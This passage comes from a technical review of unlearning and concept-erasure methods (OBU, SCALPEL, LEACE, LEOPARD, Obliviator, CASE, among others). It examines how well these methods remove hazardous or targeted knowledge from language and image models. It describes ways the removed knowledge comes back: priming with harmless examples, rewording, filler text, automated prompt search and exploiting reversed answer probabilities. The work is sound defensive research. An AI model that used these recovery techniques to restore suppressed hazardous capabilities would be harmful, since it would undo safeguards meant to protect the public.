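All of the harmless response survives, but so does 64% of the hazardous one. Protecting a neighbouring concept also protects whatever the target shares with it. For single directions, the fraction that survives is the square of their dot product, here 0.8². If the dot product were 0.95, 90% of the hazardous response would survive. The size of the overlap in practice is unclear because Ronchetti did not measure how close harmless and hazardous questions lie in activation space.

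Like attenuation, surgery keeps the information in this example and can be undone. It gives the activation (x₁, x₂) the response that W would have given to (x₁ − 0.48x₂, 0.64x₂), and those two numbers determine x₁ and x₂. In larger spaces, surgery fully deletes only hazardous directions that are exactly at right angles to the benign subspace.

A different edit could remove f completely and leave b unchanged. Replacing (x₁, x₂) with (x₁ − 1.33x₂, 0) turns f into zero and b into itself. But it stretches some activations, and any noise along them, by a factor of 1.67, the minimum given earlier for two directions with a dot product of 0.8. The projected adapter could learn this edit, since its formula restricts only the response to b. When directions overlap, a developer must therefore choose between an incomplete removal and one that disturbs other activations.

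*KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same conflict: confining updates to directions the retain set doesn't use hinders removal, because forget and retain activations are entangled. Its method therefore also permits changes along directions that the retain set uses only slightly. Raising the cut-off for how much use is allowed makes removal easier but protects less of the retained knowledge.

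### Results on four models

The table gives Ronchetti's results at the 95% threshold, all in percent. The last column is the share of the 519 hazardous test questions that the model answered instead of refusing.

| Model | Edit | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Hazardous questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | None | 41.1 | 57.1 | 30.6 |
| | Projected adapter | 40.6 | 56.3 | 23.3 |
| | Surgery | 39.1 | 54.6 | 40.8 |
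| Qwen3.5-4B | None | 49.3 | 73.9 | 22.5 |
| | Projected adapter | 48.0 | 72.9 | 3.9 |
| | Surgery | 48.2 | 73.2 | 22.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | None | 42.7 | 58.0 | 98.8 |
| | Projected adapter | 42.1 | 58.2 | 99.6 |
| | Surgery | 41.6 | 57.3 | 99.6 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | None | 38.4 | 52.4 | 78.0 |
| | Projected adapter | 28.1 | 32.3 | 66.9 |
| | Surgery | 31.5 | 41.1 | 73.2 |

OBU hardly changed the WMDP score on three of the models. The score fell substantially only on Granite, where MMLU fell too. The projected adapter lowered Granite's scores by 10.3 points on WMDP and 20.1 on MMLU, about three quarters of its margin above chance on each, which looks like general damage. A stricter threshold reduced both the damage and the removal. With surgery at 99%, Granite still scored 47.9% on MMLU, but it also scored 36.0% on WMDP.

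Ronchetti reports close to 100% accuracy on harmless questions for every model and edit, but this figure counts any answer that is not a refusal as correct. Granite's compliance with harmless questions went from 99.6% to 99.8% while its MMLU score fell by 20 points, so the figure does not measure whether answers are right. It therefore does not show how much knowledge of defensive cybersecurity the edited models kept, which OBU was meant to preserve.

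The best result, on Qwen3.5-4B, is mainly an increase in refusals. The edited model answered 97 fewer of the 519 hazardous questions. If the test set has the benchmark's usual mix, only about 61 of its questions carry the cybersecurity label, so more than a third of the change must have come from questions about other concepts, such as fraud or disinformation, even though the adapter trained only on cybersecurity passages. SmolLM3 almost never refused before or after the edit. Ronchetti suggests that making technical text less probable shifts a model towards refusals only if it already tends to refuse.

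Projected adapters can lower a target score without the joint fall seen on Granite. In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained adapters of the same form on Zephyr-7B. They lowered its WMDP cybersecurity score from 44.7% to 27.7%, while MMLU fell only from 57.7% to 57.5%. The MMLU subjects closest to cybersecurity fell more, from 55.3% to 52.3%, but that is still a small loss for bringing the WMDP score near chance.

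Unlike OBU's, their training teaches the model a safe reply to each hazardous question, makes the original answer less probable, and includes a loss for the retain set. It also edits more matrices and uses more training. An ablation on ToFU, a dataset about invented authors, suggests that the retain loss matters most for preserving the model's other abilities. General utility fell from 0.686 to 0.612 without the projection, and to zero without the retain loss, even with the projection still in place. A projection alone may therefore not protect those abilities well enough, which would help explain OBU's result on Granite.

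### Priming with a harmless example

Ronchetti next tested whether a prompt could undo the effect on Qwen3.5-4B. Each prompt contained up to four harmless questions with their answers, followed by a hazardous question. The table shows the percentage of hazardous questions that the model then answered. The unconstrained adapter is trained the same way as OBU's adapter, but without the benign projection.

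| Model version | No examples | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 17.92 | 37.38 | 19.27 | 15.99 |
| Projected adapter | 1.54 | 15.80 | 12.14 | 10.40 |
| Surgery | 18.69 | 30.06 | 15.80 | 12.14 |
| Unconstrained adapter | 4.24 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.19 |

One harmless example raised the projected adapter's compliance from 1.54% to 15.80%, or from 8 questions to 82. The unedited model also became more compliant, so part of the rise is unrelated to unlearning. But the adapter's advantage also shrank, from a 91% cut in compliance with no examples to 58% with one and 35% with four. Surgery raised compliance on direct questions by only four questions out of 519.

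This is a weak test of whether knowledge comes back. The adapter had lowered Qwen's WMDP score by only about a point, so the model still had nearly all the knowledge the multiple-choice questions measure. The harmless example made it answer more often, but the test does not score whether those answers were correct or useful to an attacker. The figures also depend on the set-up. The unedited model complied with 22.5% of the hazardous questions in the main experiment and 17.92% here, a difference Ronchetti does not explain.

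The unconstrained adapter did slightly worse than OBU on direct questions, but it resisted priming almost completely and complied with as many harmless questions. Ronchetti attributes this resistance to the unconstrained edit disrupting the model's processing of the harmless examples, which OBU preserves. If so, OBU's protection of harmless abilities also allows priming to work. Ronchetti gives no MMLU score for the unconstrained adapter, so it is unclear whether its resistance came with a loss of other knowledge.

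### A relearning test with little to relearn

Ronchetti also trained the edited versions of Qwen for 100 steps on 200 cybersecurity passages that the edit had not used. The unconstrained adapter had lowered WMDP accuracy from 49.37% to 47.26%. It regained half of that loss within 30 steps and ended at 49.82%, slightly above the unedited model. The two OBU versions started at 48.16% and 48.36%, and neither regained half of its loss.

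Those losses were tiny. The projected adapter lost 1.21 points, or 24 of 1,987 questions, so regaining half of that would have meant 12 more correct answers. Chance alone typically moves a score on a test of this length by about a point. Ronchetti acknowledges that the margin is narrow. Because the edit removed almost nothing, there was little to relearn, and the result cannot support a claim of durable removal.

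### Removing 24 capabilities with SCALPEL

OBU aims at a subject. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, instead try to remove whole capabilities, such as translation or moral reasoning, with very small weight changes. They train an adapter on every attention and feed-forward matrix of a model, and limit each adapter to two directions. For a question with a right and a wrong answer, the main loss is

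log p(right) − log p(wrong)

Lowering it reduces the model's preference for the right answer. A penalty on the adapter's output for general text limits damage elsewhere. This penalty is a soft version of OBU's constraint, since it discourages changes to ordinary activations without ruling them out. It does not specifically protect capabilities related to the one being removed.

Fu and colleagues removed 24 capabilities from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one at a time. Before any edit, the model's perplexity was 11.12 and its overall capability was 0.497. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. Overall capability is the average accuracy on all 24 tasks, scored on separate questions.

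| Capability removed | Accuracy on it, before and after | Perplexity after | Overall capability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical computation | 100.0% → 0.0% | 11.11 | 0.516 |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4% → 19.4% | 11.21 | 0.480 |
| Common sense | 94.9% → 56.4% | 12.42 | 0.379 |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1% → 24.1% | 17.18 | 0.426 |
| Language generation | 100.0% → 77.8% | 50.60 | 0.415 |
| Spatial reasoning | 72.5% → 75.0% | 11.04 | 0.519 |
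| Average of all 24 | 67.5% → 41.6% | 13.90 | 0.472 |

The damage to other abilities varied widely. Removing mathematics eliminated that ability on the test without visible harm elsewhere, while removing common sense reduced the model's overall capability by almost a quarter. Removing language generation alone accounts for more than half of the average rise in perplexity. Fu and colleagues suggest that abilities like this one rely on circuitry that the model also uses for many other things. Each accuracy comes from a test set of roughly 20 to 40 questions, so the apparent improvement in spatial reasoning may be due to a single question.

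An average over 24 tasks can also hide damage to nearby knowledge. If the score on one task of typical difficulty fell to zero and the others stayed the same, overall capability would fall by only about 0.02. Removing moral reasoning lowered it by 0.017, but Fu and colleagues do not break that figure down by task, so the loss could be in moral reasoning itself, in a related skill such as emotional understanding, or spread across all the tasks.

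They also didn't test whether the knowledge could be recovered, and some of their scores suggest that it is still there. In their main experiments, accuracy is the share of questions on which the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, so random guessing would score about 50%. If the same definition applies to the 24 capabilities, a score of 0% on mathematics means that the model gave the wrong answer a higher probability every time. This can happen because the loss keeps falling after the two probabilities become equal. In one example about who received a gift, the right name's probability went from 0.312 above the wrong name's to 0.224 below it. A tester who noticed such a reversal could recover the right answers by picking whichever option the model rated lower.

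## What linear erasure leaves behind

Suppose each activation has two numbers, each either 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. A concept is present when the two numbers have the same sign. The activations with the concept, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), average (0, 0), and so do those without it, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The activations therefore have zero covariance with the concept, and LEACE returns them all unchanged. Multiplying the two numbers still reveals the concept, because the product is 1 when it is present and −1 when it is absent.

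A language model's later layers can compute something equivalent to that product. A feed-forward layer multiplies the activation by a matrix, sets negative results to zero or nearly so, and multiplies again. If one unit computes x₁ + x₂ and another computes −x₁ − x₂, their outputs after the middle step add up to 2 when the signs match and 0 when they differ. The layer can write that sum into the residual stream along a single direction, where a linear probe can read it. A linear probe may therefore find a concept at one layer that no linear probe could find at the layer before.

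A projection can remove this concept, but only if it removes the right direction. Projecting out the first number leaves the second, which is 1 half the time in both groups, so no predictor can do better than guessing. Projecting out the direction (1, 1) turns both activations with the concept into (0, 0) and leaves the other two unchanged, so the concept is still perfectly readable. The class averages are equal after either projection, so they can't be used to distinguish the projection that removes the concept from the one that doesn't.

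### Erasing with kernels

One remedy is to add products and other nonlinear combinations as extra coordinates, then erase the concept in that larger space. Kernels make this computationally practical. A kernel measures the similarity between two activations as their dot product after a fixed nonlinear map. For activations of two numbers, a polynomial kernel of degree 2 corresponds to a map into six coordinates, one of which is the product x₁x₂ up to a constant factor. In the sign example, the two groups have different averages along that coordinate, so linear erasure can remove the difference.

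In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) ran R-LACE's contest between a projection and a predictor in spaces of this kind, removing one direction. They then had to turn the result back into an ordinary vector, but an exact match may not exist. For example, if we erase the product coordinate for (1, 1), we need two numbers that are both 1 but whose product is 0, which is impossible. They trained a small network to find a vector that comes close.

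They tested the method on gender in GloVe word vectors, where classifiers with every kernel were more than 99% accurate before erasure. When the classifier used the same kernel and settings as the eraser, average accuracy fell to 59% for polynomial kernels, 69% for Gaussian ones and 75% for Laplace ones. The protection mostly disappeared when the classifier changed. A classifier using a polynomial kernel with different settings reached 98%, and a neural network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the eraser had used. Combining several kernels in the eraser did not help. The edit hardly affected how well the vectors matched human judgements of word similarity, but classifiers could still recover gender, so this result is little guide to how much removing it completely would harm the vectors.

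Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* why the protection fails to transfer. Linear erasure in a kernel's space blocks only predictors that are linear in that space. Suppose that after an edit the product x₁x₂ is always 0 in one group, and equally often 1 and −1 in the other. Its average is 0 in both groups, but its square separates them perfectly.

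### What perfect erasure can keep

A stricter goal is to hide the concept from every possible predictor. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much other information an eraser can keep if it achieves this. Let h be the activation, z the concept and r the eraser's output. The mutual information I(r; h) is the number of bits that r reveals about h, and H(h | z) is the uncertainty about h, in bits, that remains once z is known. Perfect erasure means I(r; z) = 0, and it implies

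I(r; h) = I(r; h | z) ≤ H(h | z)

The eraser takes only h as input, so once h is known, z gives no further information about r. The information r carries about h therefore equals the information it carries about h and z together. That total is the sum of the information r carries about z, which is zero, and the information it carries about h once z is known, which cannot exceed the uncertainty in h given z.

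The four activations in the sign example are equally likely, so they carry 2 bits of information. Knowing the concept leaves two possibilities, so a perfect eraser can keep at most 1 bit, and projecting out the first number keeps exactly that. The paper also gives a bound for imperfect erasers, which leak at least one bit about the concept for every bit they keep beyond H(h | z). An eraser that kept 1.5 bits here would leak at least half a bit.

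The derivation assumes that there are finitely many possible activations, that they outnumber the values of the concept, and that no activation occurs with more than one value of the concept. The last assumption means that the activation determines the concept, so the unavoidable loss equals the concept's entropy. For a yes-or-no concept, this is at most 1 bit, however much other information the activation contains.

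An eraser can reach the bound only in favourable cases. The paper constructs such an eraser for groups whose activations have the same list of probabilities, in any order. It pairs each activation in one group with an equally likely activation in the other and sends both to the same output. If the groups are equally common and contain two activations each, with probabilities of 50% and 50% in one group and 90% and 10% in the other, the bound is 0.73 bits. Sending both groups to two equally common outputs, which requires splitting the 90% activation at random, hides the concept but keeps only 0.55 bits.

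A count of bits also doesn't reflect what they mean. If all the activations are equally likely, every pairing keeps the same number of bits, so the eraser could give a text on culturing anthrax the same output as a cake recipe. A language model's later layers couldn't use such an output sensibly without retraining. The theorem therefore gives an upper bound on the information an eraser can keep, and an eraser that leaves a language model working could lose far more than that bound implies.

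The assumption of finitely many activations is reasonable for word vectors, since a vocabulary is finite, but a language model's activation depends on all the preceding text. When *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* applied its method to word vectors and GPT-4 text embeddings, it had to estimate the probabilities from samples. The method leaked less than competing methods at similar utility, but its guarantee of perfect erasure does not hold with estimated probabilities.

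### Matching whole distributions

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, go back to orthogonal projection but use a stricter test for choosing it. Instead of requiring the two groups to have the same average, their method, LEOPARD, tries to give them the same distribution. It measures the gap between the groups as

D = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

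where a and a′ are projected activations from one group, b and b′ are from the other, and k is a Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. D is zero only if the distributions are the same. In the sign example, D is zero after projecting out the first number. It is positive after projecting out (1, 1), because one group then sits entirely at (0, 0). Minimising D would therefore pick the right projection.

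The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. D removed strong linear differences poorly, so the better version of the method first uses an ordinary projection to equalise the group averages.

The table gives results for removing gender from BERT's 768-dimensional activations for short biographies. FaRM and KRaM are earlier methods that train neural networks to erase concepts. All the probes are also neural networks.

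| Method | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Chance | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Removing 618 of the 768 dimensions brought gender accuracy to within 2.4 points of chance, but it also lowered profession accuracy by 14.5 points. LEACE, which protects only against linear probes, lowered profession accuracy by two points on similar data. Some of the extra loss may be unavoidable, because gender and profession are correlated in these biographies. Some of the fall in gender accuracy may also come from deleting four fifths of the space, regardless of which directions were deleted. Removing 618 random directions for comparison would help measure this effect.

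LEOPARD did less well on tweets, where the concept was whether the writer used African-American or Standard American English. With only 15 dimensions kept, probe accuracy for dialect was still 57.2%, against 50% by chance, and sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. FaRM and KRaM both lowered dialect accuracy to 53.7% and kept sentiment accuracy at 73.9%. Saillenfest and Lemberger accept that a linear projection is inherently limited when a concept is encoded nonlinearly, because hiding the concept may require deleting a large subspace.

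Removing many dimensions is a serious problem for a language model because its later layers normally receive all of them. BERT could barely predict words after INLP removed 738 dimensions, even though an orthogonal projection leaves the remaining ones in their original places, where later layers can still use them.

### Obliviator

Akbari and colleagues give up projection altogether. Their method, Obliviator, repeats two steps:

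1. Train a network to transform the activations so that the output depends as little as possible on the concept, but still depends on the original activation and, if one is available, on a task label. The measure of dependence is built from kernels and, with a suitable kernel, is zero only when two quantities are statistically independent.
2. Look for functions of the output that correlate with the information to be kept and have no covariance with the concept. Their values become the input to the next round.

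After erasure with Obliviator, the most accurate of several nonlinear probes predicted gender in the biographies and dialect in the tweets at about chance. With the best of the older methods, the most accurate probe was still 8 to 14 points above chance, depending on the dataset and on whether BERT had been fine-tuned for the task.

KRaM, one of the older methods, came within 3 points of chance on the biographies in Saillenfest and Lemberger's test. In the most comparable experiment here, with BERT's weights unchanged, no older method came closer than 8 points. The two groups trained the methods separately, so the probes may not explain all of the difference, but it is still a reason not to treat one probe's failure as proof of erasure, including in Obliviator's own results.

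Obliviator preserves more utility when it is given labels for the task to be protected. When it removed dialect from the tweets, task accuracy fell very little with these labels and more noticeably without them. Removing gender from the biographies lowered profession accuracy more, especially towards the end of the process, but the loss was mild with activations from DeepSeek-LLM-7B and profession labels. Akbari and colleagues take this as a sign that the loss comes partly from how a particular model entangles the two concepts, and not only from their connection in the real world.

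Unlearning is harder than this test in two ways. A developer who removes hazardous biology wants to keep everything else the model can do, and no single label covers all of that. Obliviator also outputs representations in new coordinates, which a language model's later layers couldn't use without retraining. The results show that an eraser can hide gender from strong probes while preserving a chosen task, but they are weaker evidence that an eraser could hide a whole subject inside a working language model.

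### Frozen and refitted probes

The methods above try to defeat nonlinear probes, but a removal can fail even against linear ones. Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this by removing information about the language in which a mathematics problem was written. In four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they estimated the language subspace in two ways, using 7,500 problems, each in eleven languages. The first method takes the directions that separate the languages' average activations. The second subtracts the average over all translations of a problem from each translation's activation, then finds the leading directions of what remains.

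They then projected ten directions out of the activations for a different set of 250 problems, in the same eleven languages, and trained linear probes to identify the language. They kept all translations of a problem together in either the training or the test data, so that a probe could not succeed by recognising the problem. They trained a frozen probe on the original activations and tested it on the projected ones, and they trained and tested a refitted probe on projected activations.

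The table shows the frozen probe's accuracy after four kinds of removal, all at the same layer of each model. Chance accuracy is about 9%.

| Model | Language averages | Translation differences | High-variance directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 44.1% | 36.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 92.5% | 99.2% | 100% |
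| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 49.4% | 29.1% | 100% |

The refitted probe scored 100% in every cell of this table, and never below 99.7% at any layer or number of directions (up to 100) that Punglia and colleagues tried. From the frozen probe alone, we might have concluded that the projection had removed much of the language information from three of the models.

A small example shows how a frozen probe and a refitted one can give such different results. Suppose activations have two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and French texts are at (20, 1) while Thai texts are at (0, −1). A linear probe whose boundary is as far as possible from both groups classifies a text as French if x₁ + 0.1x₂ is above 10. Projecting out x₁ moves the groups to (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their scores are now 0.1 and −0.1, both below 10, so the frozen probe classifies every text as Thai. A probe refitted after the projection uses x₂ and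 classifies every text correctly.

A frozen probe therefore measures whether the edit disrupts a decoder trained on the original activations. This is useful because a language model's later layers are such decoders, but it tests for suppression. Testing for removal requires a refitted probe. The third column of results shows the effect of removing directions that Punglia and colleagues found without language labels, by looking only for large variation. Removing these often degraded the frozen probe's performance more than removing the language directions did, so a frozen probe's failure is poor evidence that a subspace was specific to the concept.

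The refitted probe's success is consistent with LEACE's theorem. The first estimate captures all ten directions along which eleven averages can differ, so the theorem holds on the 7,500 problems used to find them. The guarantee did not carry over to the test, which used different problems, translated by professionals instead of by machine. At the layers where the subspace fitted worst, it held only 24% to 45% of the squared length of the difference between two translations of a new problem. A developer who estimates a hazardous subspace from biology papers runs the same risk when users ask questions in a chat window.

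Editing the language subspace can still change a model's behaviour. In a separate experiment, Punglia and colleagues shrank the language component in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B and enlarged it in the last layers. The most accurate version raised accuracy on the mathematics problems from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of answers in the language of the question fell from 99.8% to 80.6%. Writing the prompt's worked examples in English or Chinese, without any edit, improved accuracy by a similar amount, and the model again answered more often in a language other than the question's. An edit can therefore change behaviour by making the model answer in a different way, while the targeted information is still in place.

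### A trace that only a nonlinear probe finds

*Hidden not Deleted* studies a case in which linear probes fail. It uses a small autoencoder that compresses 16 features into four numbers, then estimates all 16 from those numbers. Each feature is present in 10% of inputs, independently of the others. The researchers trained the network to stop outputting one feature, B.

When they trained only the output side, the feature was easy to bring back. A linear probe could still find B in the four hidden numbers. The output for B was at chance because its score had dropped below zero, and the network replaces negative scores with zero. Restoring only the constant added to that score raised AUROC from 0.504 to 0.820.

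The result changed when training also updated the encoder, which produces the hidden numbers. The table shows averages over 30 networks, starting with the state after output-side training. The length column gives the length of the vector through which B enters the hidden numbers, and the other columns give the AUROC for detecting B. The tree probe combines many small decision trees, so it can pick out narrow ranges of values.

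| Encoder training | Length of B's vector | Linear probe | Tree probe | Tree probe with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| With all outputs | 0.0023 | 0.511 | 0.722 | 0.502 |
| With the other 15 outputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| With the other 15 outputs, B absent from inputs | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |

Training on the other outputs shrank B's vector to about one eightieth of its length, even with no penalty on B itself. B shares four numbers with 15 other features and carries no information about them, so it acts as noise when the network reconstructs them. Under simplifying assumptions, the paper proves that this noise adds an error proportional to the square of B's contribution, which training then reduces. In the control (last row), B was absent from the inputs, so there was no noise to reduce and the vector kept its length.

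The remaining trace of B probably comes from inputs with few other features. In about a fifth of inputs, none of the other 15 features is present, so the hidden numbers are exactly zero without B and very slightly different from zero with it. A tree can separate those cases, but a linear probe has to use the same weights there as on inputs where other features mask B. Perfect detection in that fifth alone would give an AUROC of about 0.68, close to the measured 0.72.

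Noise destroys such a trace, as the last column shows. When the researchers added random noise 10% as large as the hidden numbers typically were before suppression, the tree probe fell to chance on both kinds of weakened network. The noise hardly affected the probe where B's vector still had its full length. This fits the earlier result that shrinking a component becomes irreversible only when noise is added afterwards.

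It is unclear how often something similar happens in language models. Their activations contain many other features, so the clean background that makes B detectable here may never occur. The tree analysis was also exploratory, and the network is tiny. But the result clearly shows that a feature can remain even when a linear probe and an attempt to restore the output have both failed.

### Leakage within groups

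A probe can also miss a concept because it lacks context, such as the task label. LEACE can leave a concept readable among examples with the same task label, and He and colleagues measured this leak on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has been treated. Of the X-rays with a tube, 88% show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube.

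They applied LEACE to an image model's embeddings of the X-rays and compared it with their own variant, which equalises the averages within each diagnosis. Each attacker in the table is a probe trained to detect the tube, and the scores are AUROCs on new patients.

| Test | No edit | LEACE | Within-diagnosis variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
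| The same, linear attacker only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, an attacker with the embedding scores 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis, where the diagnosis is no help. Two common audits would miss this leak. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser scores exactly 0.5, as LEACE guarantees. An attacker with only the embedding scores 0.804, less than the 0.886 available from the diagnosis alone, so the embedding seems to reveal nothing extra.

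Most of that leak is nonlinear. The linear attacker scores only 0.606, and part of that comes from fitting the eraser on different patients. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same embeddings they attacked, the linear attacker scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups. Their variant lowered both scores to about 0.5 but did not reduce the nonlinear leak. It does less damage to the task, lowering the linear probe's score for collapsed lungs by only 0.042, compared with 0.176 for LEACE.

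Their tests on photographs of faces lead to the same conclusion. After LEACE, a linear attacker without the task label averaged 0.54 to 0.55 on new faces, depending on the image model, while a neural network averaged 0.86 to 0.90. Within groups, LEACE left 91.5% to 97.3% of the original advantage over chance. The grouping made little difference because most pairs of facial attributes are only weakly associated, but the attacker's ability to use nonlinear patterns mattered a lot.

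Perfect erasure would leave nothing for even a nonlinear predictor to find in the activation, but context could still make the secret recoverable, as He and colleagues also point out. In the sign example, let the second number be the secret and suppose that an eraser keeps only the product of the two. The product is 1 half the time whatever the secret is, so no predictor can learn anything about the secret from the product alone. But anyone who knows the first number can multiply it by the product to get the secret. In a language model, the prompt could in principle supply the first number. The model could then recover the secret even though a probe on the activation alone would find nothing.

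## Testing recovery with reworded prompts and filler text

Anyone who can prompt a model can reword a question to test whether a concept has been removed. A model that no longer answers a direct question about a virus may still answer if the user describes the virus without naming it, switches to another language, or puts unrelated text before the question.

New wording can get past a projection because researchers fit the projection to particular prompts. Suppose short questions naming a virus shift the activation by (2, 0, 0) compared with questions on other subjects, so the fit finds the direction (1, 0, 0). A roundabout description of the same virus might shift the activation by (1.2, 1.6, 0), which has the same length. Projection reduces that shift to (0, 1.6, 0), leaving 80% of its length for later layers to use. The removed direction held only 36% of the squared length. That figure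 is realistic, since at the worst-fitting layers that Punglia and colleagues tested, their language subspace held 24% to 45% for new problems.

A reworded prompt can also bypass RMU by not triggering its edit, which can't happen with a projection applied to every text.

If rewording the questions doesn't bring the ability back, the reworded questions may be harder to answer. A tester therefore also needs the original model's score on them, which the jailbreak test of SSPU lacked.

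### Text embeddings and activations in image models

Image generators offer a direct test of whether a subspace fitted to a few prompts covers other wordings. A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors called embeddings, and at each step the model's cross-attention layers mix information from the embeddings into the picture. The embeddings depend only on the prompt, while a cross-attention layer's output activations also depend on the picture so far.

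Several erasers find a concept's directions from the embeddings of short prompts that name it. Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, used activations instead. For most concepts, they ran six short prompts from ten random starting points for ten steps each, which gives 600 activations per layer. Singular value decomposition then gives the subspace to remove, with projection P_F. Activations for nine similar concepts give a protected subspace, with projection P_R. The edit multiplies the weights that bring the text into each layer by

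E = I − P_F(I − P_R)

Ronchetti's closed-form surgery applies the same rule to a matrix's input instead of its output. Moon and colleagues call their method CASE, but called it PURE in an earlier version of the paper.

The researchers compared a subspace built from embeddings with one built from activations, using the same six prompts for both. In each subspace, they trained a classifier to tell the target concept from similar ones, then tested it on longer and more varied prompts for the target. The activation-based classifier recognised about five times as many of these prompts as the embedding-based one. This measure excludes false alarms, so the edited models provide better evidence.

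The table shows how often a detector found the target in the images, over 10,000 varied prompts per concept, and how often it found similar concepts when the prompt asked for those. UCE and CURE both work from text embeddings.

| Concepts removed | Measure | No edit | UCE | CURE | CASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artistic styles | Target | 65.5% | 37.2% | 42.7% | 20.7% |
| | Similar concepts | 63.6% | 14.0% | 58.7% | 60.1% |
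| Cartoon characters | Target | 85.5% | 1.1% | 46.3% | 7.7% |
| | Similar concepts | 66.3% | 48.2% | 58.3% | 59.8% |
| Celebrities | Target | 68.5% | 0.2% | 48.2% | 10.2% |
| | Similar concepts | 62.1% | 47.4% | 58.9% | 60.7% |

CURE combines its subspaces much as CASE does, and it left the target in nearly half of the images. But UCE, which redirects the target's embeddings to a more general concept, removed the characters and celebrities more completely than CASE did. An eraser built from text embeddings can therefore work even when the wording varies, though UCE did much more damage to similar concepts.

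The earlier version, *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models* (2026), attributes the leaks to paraphrases that evoke a concept without naming it. But one of its example prompts asks for Pikachu, by name, running up a mountain, so the results must partly concern longer and more varied sentences that still contain the name.

Moon and colleagues also varied the prompts used to build each subspace for Pikachu. Without a protected subspace, both versions removed Pikachu but badly damaged similar characters. As Moon and colleagues protected more characters, Pikachu returned quickly in the text-based version and more slowly in the activation-based one. Replacing the six short prompts with natural sentences improved removal in both. A developer removing hazardous biology from a language model could likewise fit the subspace to questions in many styles as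 well as to research papers.

CASE also resisted prompts found by automated search. One search method recovered nudity in 34.7% of attempts against CASE and 98.3% against CURE. Some of this robustness probably comes from removing more, since CASE had no protected subspace for this concept. CASE's score for preserving nearby concepts fell from 60.9% to 40.2%, while CURE's was 57.4%.

Another remedy is to search for prompts that bring the concept back, then add their directions to the subspace. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) does this for image models with a method called PARSE, which also limits the damage to other images. A wording that the search misses may still recover the concept.

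### Eight unlearning methods under ten rewordings

Jang and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions, using models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 families. They used another language model to turn each question into a dialogue or a poem, remove its technical terms, replace them with variables, or translate it. They also tested the unchanged questions with meaningless filler text in English, Latin or Hindi in front of them.

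They measured knowledge in three ways. Output accuracy takes the next token the model produces and accepts only A, B, C or D. Logit accuracy compares the model's scores (logits) for those four letters, even if the model would have produced something else. Linear probes are trained to predict the correct answer from the activations at each layer.

The table gives logit accuracy for the unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The original model scores about 70% on the plain questions. The column of other rewordings shows the lowest and highest scores across nine rewordings, including three translations. TinyMMLU is a 100-question sample of MMLU.

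| Method | Plain questions | Hindi filler | Other rewordings | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PB&J | 32.3% | 32.2% | 30.1–35.2% | 61.2% |
| Representation rerouting | 32.4% | 32.3% | 29.7–32.7% | 58.5% |
| RMU | 27.3% | 27.6% | 25.1–29.9% | 53.3% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 30.0% | 27.7% | 24.7–31.7% | 50.1% |
| TAR | 27.1% | 31.0% | 25.6–29.5% | 49.6% |
| Gradient difference | 27.4% | 24.8% | 24.7–28.8% | 45.6% |
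| RepNoise | 25.3% | 24.7% | 24.4–26.8% | 37.2% |
| ELM | 32.5% | 54.7% | 30.2–38.7% | 58.1% |

The scores for PB&J, RMU and representation rerouting hardly changed. PB&J scored highest when the questions were rewritten as poems, 2.9 points above its score on the plain questions. A single score on this test typically varies by about 1.3 points by chance, so a gain of that size is not unusual for the best of ten attempts.

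The flat scores of RepNoise and gradient difference are weaker evidence of targeted removal, because both models lost a lot of general ability. A model that struggles with ordinary questions will struggle with reworded ones too. PB&J kept more general ability than any other method in the table, so its flat scores are harder to explain by a general loss of ability. But those scores don't show that the knowledge is gone, since Che and colleagues recovered most of it by tampering with the model.

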